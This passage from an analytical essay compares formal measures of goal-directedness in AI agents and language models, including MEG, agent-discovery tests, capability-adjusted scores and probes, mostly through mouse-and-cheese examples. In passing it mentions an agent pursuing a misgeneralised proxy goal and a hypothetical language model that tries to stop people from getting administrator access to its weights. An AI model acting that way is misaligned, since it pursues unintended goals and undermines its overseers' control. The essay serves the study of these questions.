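| Cheese on the right 99% of the time | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
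| Cheese on the right 50% of the time | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cheese on the right 1% of the time | −0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cheese on either side equally, moves reversed | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Does the decision rule ever change? | No | No | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues accept that, by this standard, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. They draw the same distinction between an AI's training process, which adapts, and the finished policy, which generally doesn't. When a reader asked about spinal reflexes, one of them replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution.

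This definition is a reasonable account of where the purposes of simple things come from. But an evaluator usually wants to know what a trained policy will pursue once deployed, which is also what MEG tries to measure. A CoinRun agent that has finished training does not count as an agent under this definition, yet it runs competently to the wrong place.

### Complaints about the test

MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers, and the MEG paper lists several criticisms of the earlier one. One is that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In the MEG paper's mouse example, the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse sees. If the position is relabelled as the mechanism that determines which move gets the cheese, the mouse's reaction to it counts as a change of decision rule. The *Discovering Agents* algorithm then finds an agent where it found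 none before, although the causal structure is essentially the same. MEG gives both versions the same score.

Kenton and colleagues offer a way to distinguish interventions on mechanisms from interventions on ordinary variables. Suppose the mouse plays the game many times. An intervention on a mechanism lasts through every round, so the mouse can learn about it, while an intervention on an ordinary variable affects a single round after the mouse has finished learning. A commenter on their summary of the paper objected that people can revise a policy in response to a single event. This seems right, so the division fails for the most capable agents, though it works for slow learners.

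The relabelling also shows that the two approaches are closer than they seem. A mouse that sees the cheese on the left and goes left is adapting to its world, and it gets a positive MEG score as long as the cheese's position varies. The always-right mouse scores 0 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, because the environment already varies the cheese's position as an experiment would. MEG does not test how the mouse responds to changes that rarely or never occur in its environment.

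Another complaint is that the test gives only a yes or no, so a mouse that adapts slowly and one that adapts at once both count as agents. The algorithm does work this way, but the idea doesn't require it. In their 2023 post, MacDermott and colleagues suggested grading adaptation by how fast it happens and by how much performance the agent loses under an intervention. They also proposed considering which changes to its environment and utility the agent can adapt to.

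A related weakness is that the proof of correctness assumes agents respond optimally to every intervention. The 80% mouse doesn't, and MEG was designed for fallible agents like it. The journal version's abstract, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), accordingly says the algorithm works given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

MacDermott and colleagues also call the algorithm theoretical. The icy mouse has three variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs to test. Even if each of the six had only two possible values, finding the arrows could take 480 comparisons between experiments. Everitt said in 2022 that the main value of such work was conceptual and that whether practical algorithms existed was almost irrelevant, but MEG does have algorithms that run.

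Interventions are still needed. The content recommender described earlier always shows one kind of post, which also shifts users' political opinions. MEG gives it the top score for goal-directedness towards opinions, but the effect could be a coincidence. To test this, one could change which posts shift opinions, retrain the recommender, and see whether it shows different posts.

### What MEG under interventions would have to specify

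MacDermott and colleagues say MEG's primary drawback is that it doesn't generalise outside the observed distribution. They suggest that a "true" goal might predict behaviour across many distribution shifts, while a spurious goal predicts it only on a particular distribution, perhaps because it correlates with the true goal there. Computing MEG on the distributions that interventions produce might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they left this to future work, and nobody seems to have published it since.

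It would first need a set of interventions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) offers one way to describe them, as matrices that move probability between the values of a variable. This family is very broad, because for any starting distribution some matrix produces any other. The distributions before and after a shift also don't identify the shift. Suppose the cheese is on the right with odds of 99:1. Moving it from right to left about half the time would make the odds 50:50, and so would placing it by coin toss, but the two changes would have different effects if the cheese began mostly on the left. So the modeller has to choose which changes count, much as they already have to choose the target variables.

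The definition would also have to specify whether the agent may relearn after each change. If the agent can't relearn, the score describes the finished policy, and the reflex mouse does well until someone reverses its moves. Allowing relearning would make the score describe the policy together with the process that trained it.

The score also depends on whether one model agent has to fit every setting. Suppose the interventions put the cheese on the right 99% of the time in one setting and 1% of the time in the other. The always-right mouse has an unsigned score of 0.64 in each, first for seeking cheese and then for avoiding it, so the average is also 0.64. A single rationality parameter β for both settings gives 0, because the mouse gets the cheese half the time overall. We clearly want the score of 0, which requires β, or at least its sign, to stay the same across settings.

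Even with a single β, averaging can't undo the error if the test gets little weight. For this mouse, averaging is the same as running ordinary MEG in a new environment whose odds are the weighted average of the old ones. If the original setting gets 90% of the weight and the one with even odds gets 10%, the cheese is on the right 94% of the time and the always-right mouse still scores 0.47.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved something similar about training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy, such as reaching the corner where it usually is. If the situations that separate the two are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy can come within the tolerance of the training process. With the cheese on the right 99% of the time, always turning right loses only 1%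 of the cheese, so training that accepts a 1% shortfall can't rule it out. If training instead minimises the worst-case shortfall, an adversary can keep choosing the situations where the policy does badly, and any policy that stays within the tolerance will be close to optimal wherever the cheese is. Their grid-world experiments were consistent with this, although current methods for minimising the worst case did not always find such policies.

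This favours the worst case for MEG too, but taking the lowest score over all interventions would not work, because one possible intervention removes the cheese, and then every mouse scores 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty by using regret, the difference between a policy's utility and the best achievable utility in the same situation. MEG could use the gap between the highest possible score and the agent's own signed score. With no cheese, the gap is 0 for every mouse. With the cheese on the right 1% of the time, it is 1.33 for the always-right mouse and 0 for the one that follows the cheese. In a Markov decision process, MEG for a known utility function depends only on expected utility, so this gap would be regret expressed in nats. It would keep MEG's advantage of not depending on the units of utility.

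The closest existing test is Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, which they checked in a gridworld. It compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour in a changed environment: a mixture of many possible reward functions, each with its own predictions, and a mixture of fixed policies that pursue no goal. If the first explains the behaviour better and the agent earns little of the intended reward, the agent is pursuing some other goal, and the same calculation indicates which. Langosco and colleagues suggest using the 2008 maximum entropy model for the predictions, but that model handles gambles poorly, a problem MEG avoids. Unlike MEG, their definition needs prior probabilities for all the goals and policies, and it considers one changed environment instead of a range.

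Interventions would not rule out every spurious goal. The goal of turning right perfectly predicts the behavior of the mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, so it would pass any test that requires only accurate prediction across shifts. Leaving the mouse's moves out of the target variables excludes this goal, but has the drawback already described. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes it without that restriction, because the mouse keeps turning right however the experimenter changes the consequences of doing so.

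## Other formal measures, and whether any such score is objective

MEG compares a goal only with uniform guessing, so it can't show whether a simple rule such as "turn right" would describe a mouse's behavior better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with rules.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues also started from Dennett. In their framework a system receives inputs and returns outputs, and an observer can describe it in two ways. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a utility function, plus the assumption that the outputs come close to maximising it. The observer lists possible devices, gives each a prior weight, and takes the weighted average of the probabilities they assign to the outputs on record. This average is $M_d$, and the same calculation over possible agents gives $M_g$. If the observer starts with even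 odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

The agents are ε-greedy. Here ε is the probability of taking a non-optimal action, and all such actions are equally likely, whereas the policies behind MEG make costly mistakes rarer. MEG keeps the best-fitting level of competence, but Orseau and colleagues average over every ε from 0 to 1. For T choices between two actions, k of them optimal, the average is

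$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^k\varepsilon^{T-k}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom Tk}.$$

The paper doesn't apply this to the cheese game, but the calculation is short. Suppose the 80% mouse gets the cheese in eight trials out of ten, four out of five on each side, and getting cheese is the only goal considered. The agent hypothesis gives this record a probability of 1/(11 × 45), or 1 in 495. If devices are rules with a separate unknown probability for each side, the device hypothesis gives it 1/(6 × 5) per side, or 1 in 900 overall. This is lower because the device hypothesis spreads its probability over many mice that behave differently on the two sides. The odds that the mouse is an agent are therefore 1.8 to 1, a probability of 0.65.

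The odds grow roughly as half the square root of the number of trials, reaching 5 to 1 after 100 trials and 50 to 1 after 10,000. Under MEG, the cheese-seeking policy beats random choice by a factor of $e^{19.3}$ after 100 trials, but nearly all of that evidence is against random choice rather than against a simple rule.

The perfect mouse's probability is 0.77 after ten trials, and it too approaches 1 as the record grows. The probability measures how confident the observer should be that a goal is the better description, not how strongly the mouse pursues the goal. The always-right mouse, which gets the cheese five times in ten, has a probability of 0.01. But if the observer adds being on the right as a second goal with equal weight, the probability rises to 0.62. The result depends on the choice of candidate goals as much as MEG does.

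For a general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each device, and each utility function, by $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is the length of its shortest description in bits. A falling stone is then a device, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally short. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

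The paper points out a flaw in this prior. Any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a general planning program to the description of its goal, and that program has a fixed length. The advantage of the agent description can therefore never exceed that length, however sophisticated the behaviour. One could also penalise devices for their computing time, but agents would then face no penalty for planning, and almost everything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals, which is hard to justify except by its results.

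Their experiments used no simplicity prior. A triangle moved around a gridworld containing four coloured balloons, and the four possible goals had equal weights. The devices chose each move based on the last move and the kind of cell in front. The table gives each description's total surprise, in nats, for several paths. In each row, the description with the lower number explains the path better.

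| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal may change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

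The fifth row shows that a system that changes its goal once can look as if it isn't an agent. This could mislead any measure that assumes a single goal, including MEG. In the last row, the posterior probability of a device is 0.92, but the observer has to choose between two descriptions that explain nothing. Uniform guessing among four moves would have a lower surprise than either, at 138.6. MEG avoids this problem because its baseline is uniform guessing.

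### Policies that random goals would produce

Xu and Rivera, who wanted something easier to compute, don't test any particular goal. They compare how likely a policy is under different ways of generating policies at random:

- picking any policy, with equal probability for all
- drawing a random reward for every state or transition and finding a near-optimal policy for it
- doing the same with rewards in only a few places, which makes them sparse and should favour policies that look further ahead.

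The measure is a ratio of two of these probabilities, for example

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random rewards})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policies})}.$$

We can apply this to the mouse by treating ten trials as ten situations with a fixed response to each, which allows 1,024 policies. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, a random reward is equally likely to favour getting it or missing it. A mouse that gets it in all ten situations then has G = 512. A mouse that gets it in eight is optimal for neither kind of reward, so G = 0. Xu and Rivera address this by drawing an error rate as well as a reward. If the error rate is drawn uniformly, G is about 2.1 for the mouse that succeeds eight times and 93 for the one that always succeeds.

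If every transition has its own random reward, all 1,024 policies are equally likely to be optimal and G is 1 for each of them, so G can't distinguish between them. MEG has the same problem when the target variables include everything the agent sees and does.

Listing every possible reward function is impossible in larger problems, so Xu and Rivera generated equal numbers of policies in two of the three ways and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from random rewards, then by Bayes' rule G = p/(1 − p).

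The test problems were 10,000 small Markov decision processes with ten states and four actions. The classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in one state forever, followed by how many other states it could reach from those it visited. Policies built from rewards stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. But the classifier failed to separate sparse rewards from dense ones. Separating optimal policies from random ones was also hard when the transitions had no special structure. In that case, 10,000 random rewards produced a roughly uniform spread of optimal policies, and the most common policy came up at most three times.

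Xu and Rivera trained policies in Taxi-v3, a simulation of a taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. They trained 50 on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each, and then trained a classifier on the results. They take this as further evidence that the definition is measurable. But the sample is small, and each policy's label records how it was trained, so agreement with the label is not independent evidence of a goal.

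The same doubt applies to Xu and Rivera's work with language models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, penalising its errors on one random token, on ten, or on all of them. They treat an error signal on few tokens as analogous to a sparse reward. A classifier ranked the three kinds of model in the right order from their internal activations, even when the models were tuned on a different set of problems. But the classifier could pick up traces of how many tokens the training covered without the model pursuing anything.

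Their paper also summarises a related definition by Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed it in a 2023 account of her research agenda on AI alignment:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{u,M}\Big(\min_{\pi':\ \mathbb E_{\pi'}[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[u]}K(\pi')-K(u,M)\Big).$$

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, u is a utility function, and M is a universal computer that determines which environments count as simple and therefore likely. A policy is agentic if some goal has a short description but every policy that achieves that goal at least as well requires a long program.

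Both the 80% mouse and the perfect mouse score about zero by this definition, because the very short program "go to the side with the cheese" does at least as well as either. MEG, by contrast, gives the perfect mouse the highest score possible with two options. Kosoy's definition is closer to Dennett's view on this point, because it favours systems that can't be replaced by a simple mechanism. Nobody can compute Kosoy's score exactly, since that would require searching all utility functions and all universal computers.

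### Correcting for capability

A mouse may miss the cheese because it doesn't much want it or because it can't see well. MEG makes no distinction between the two, since in a Markov decision process the score for a known utility function depends only on expected utility. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* therefore defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has. If c is the agent's capability level, R the return on the task and $\pi_0$ the uniform policy,

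$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb E[R_\pi]-\mathbb E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb E[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb E[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where the maximum is over policies with that level of capability. The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, against 0 for random choice. If it could have reached the cheese every time, its score is 0.6. If its eyesight is so poor that 80% is the best it can do, its score is 1.

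MEG can make the same correction if the modeller knows about the mouse's eyesight. The modeller then makes the decision depend on a blurred signal that matches the cheese's true position 80% of the time. Always following the signal is the only optimal policy, and a mouse that does so scores 0.69 instead of 0.19. The formula above needs the same knowledge, and the 2025 study contributes a way to obtain it for language models.

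The researchers gave models tasks with simulated blocks and tested the component skills separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% each time. In another test, it only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used the errors from that test in 10,000 simulations to predict how well the model would build if it measured as carefully as it could.

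With three blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 cm and a tower of the tallest two averages 16.25 cm, so the scale is narrow. If a model's measuring skill would give an average of 16.2 cm but its towers average 15.9 cm, it would score (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

Another task was to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each setting.

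Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring, though the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when they also had to plan, so they scored lower than models that were worse builders.

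The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a test of how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This consistency is the best evidence that the score measures a trait of the model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills allowed.

The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tests. A model that is equally careless on the small tests and the full task would appear to have little skill and full motivation. The method also assumes that the model's goal is whatever the prompt asks for. A model trained to finish quickly might measure only once because it is pursuing speed, and would get a low score. The researchers left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, and all eight models they tested are several generations old.

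### Looking inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also takes the goal from the prompt. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It moved optimally 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It made no mistakes when there were no obstacles, and 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. The study measures distance from the optimal policy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 nats for distributions that don't overlap. The divergence would be 0.07 for the 80% mouse and 0.22 for a mouse that moves at random.

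Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a habit such as heading right. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Measures that assume the prompted goal can count this pull towards the key only as error. Known-utility MEG for reaching the goal would not be affected by the choice between the two routes, because they have equal utility. Including the key among the target variables would capture the preference, although a 67/33 split adds only 0.06 nats.

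The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activations. One probe recovered about 70% of the grid's cells. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but gave only a vague picture of the walls. Each decoded map could serve as a rough guide to where the agent took itself and the goal to be. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a weak attachment to the goal. But a random move on a map like this is optimal perhaps a quarter to half of the time, so the figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the densest mazes, the average was only 37.4%.

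After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes recovered less of the map, but the accuracy of reading off the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Changing the activations at a single layer did not change the moves, so there is still no proof that the model uses the map the probes find.

MEG gives a score of zero to a hungry mouse searching an empty grid. If a probe could recover the mouse's internal representation of the grid, a modeller could fix this fault by computing MEG on that representation instead.

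The table shows each measure's result for three mice. The second and third rows are for ten trials, five on each side, and the fifth assumes a mouse that can find the cheese every time.

| Measure | 80% mouse | Perfect mouse | Always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, in nats | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Orseau and colleagues' probability of an agent | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Xu and Rivera's G, with errors allowed | 2.1 | 93 | 0.4 |
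| Kosoy's definition | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Share of capability used | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of moves that are optimal | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Divergence from optimal, in nats | 0.07 | 0 | 0.35 |

### The case against an objective score

The 80% mouse gets 28% of the perfect mouse's score on MEG, 60% on capability used and 80% on optimal moves, and nothing about the mouse determines which of these is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such number can be an objective measure of goal-directedness. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

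1. To measure directedness towards a goal, one has to specify the goal, and any goal can be described more or less finely.
2. Causal influence diagrams describe one agent in an environment without other agents, whereas real systems deal with people and with each other.
3. Examining a system's internals doesn't settle what its goal is, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal and because what the goal is depends partly on the world outside.
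4. Several interpretations of the same behaviour can therefore be equally valid, if each predicts well in its own context.
5. So a score reveals how well a formal model fits a system, and not a property that the system has in itself.

In support of the opening premise, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would be satisfied with cream cheese, or with legal ownership of the cheese. MEG can score each reading separately, as it did with cheddar and brie, so nobody has to decide what "wanting cheese" means before measuring. Their claim that precise definitions are impractical outside toy examples is more convincing. One of their cases is a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. A model could do this in so many ways that it would be hard to write a utility function covering them all.

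To support the premise about internals, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that compute the same function can have very different weights. A probe that fails on weights may still succeed on activations, which the probes in the language-model studies used.

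### Two mice

The example given for the premise about single agents has two mice, a and b, in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move at the same time. The graph contains a loop, from a's decision to b's and back, so the joint distribution no longer factorises and a causal Bayesian network can't represent it.

The loop comes from combining two incompatible assumptions. If the mice move at the same time, neither can see the other's move before making its own. If one sees the other's move first, it moves later. Either way, the arrows run forward in time and the graph has no loop.

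To score mouse a, one can then put b's actual behaviour into the model as a chance variable, with a probability table that includes how b responds to a, such as by following it around. Suppose a walks away from the cheese to draw b off and then doubles back. Given b's habit of following, the bluff may be the best policy available to a, and a gets full credit for it.

The drawback is that the model leaves out how b would change its habits if a changed its own. Suppose there is a piece of cheese worth 2 on the left and one worth 1 on the right. Mouse a gets a piece only if b isn't guarding it, and b wants a to get as little as possible. In equilibrium, b guards the left two thirds of the time, so a expects 2/3 whichever way it goes. Mouse a goes left only a third of the time, because if it went left more often, b would do better by guarding the left more often. With b held fixed, both of a's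 options are equally good, so a scores 0. Its actual behaviour is 0.06 nats away from uniform, and the strategic explanation accounts for all of that difference.

This example was chosen to be unfavourable to MEG, since players in this kind of equilibrium are always indifferent between the options they use. When b is predictable, holding it fixed works well. For example, if b always guards the left, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69.

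Rajcic and Søgaard mention extensions of influence diagrams to several agents, but object that the number of steps needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. That is a serious practical obstacle, but something can be hard to compute and still be objective, like the best opening move in chess.

### What Dennett's view requires

By definition, a MEG score describes the fit between a model and a system, since MacDermott and colleagues always score behaviour relative to something the modeller chooses. This doesn't make the score a matter of opinion. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but everyone who measures correctly from the same place gets the same answer. In the same way, anyone who accepts the diagram and the utility function will find that the 80% mouse scores 0.19.

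Stating the goal and the diagram also shows a critic exactly what to dispute, which *The Veto Variable* counts in MEG's favour. Someone who says informally that a chatbot "wants" to please its users makes the same kinds of assumption without writing them down. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly say they could accept the measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state the modelling assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they are suitable. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call the result a measure of *goal-directedness*.

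On Dennett's account, there is nothing for MEG to measure beyond how well a goal predicts behaviour. In *True Believers*, he imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a person's body from physics alone. They might foresee each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, yet not see that many other movements would have placed the same order. Dennett held that they would be missing a pattern that is objectively there, though visible only to someone who describes the broker in terms of beliefs and desires. His view requires there to be a fact about how well a goal predicts behaviour, and a MEG score for a stated goal is a fact of that kind.

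Dennett's view doesn't require a single correct goal either. When the cheese is always on the right, the goals of getting cheese and of being on the right have equal scores. Someone who believes the mouse has one true goal, stored somewhere in its brain, will think the measure fails to identify it. For Dennett, there may be no fact about which goal is the true one until the cheese moves. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that researchers can't follow Dennett and also claim to have discovered such a hidden goal.

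AI developers and regulators have a more practical reason to worry about the modeller's choices, because the modeller may have a stake in the result. A modeller who wanted a system to look less goal-directed could list its best action as two options, or leave the variable it optimises for out of the target variables. A score used in a safety evaluation would be more credible if someone other than the developer fixed the variables and options before seeing the system's behaviour, or if the evaluators reported how much the score changed under other reasonable descriptions.
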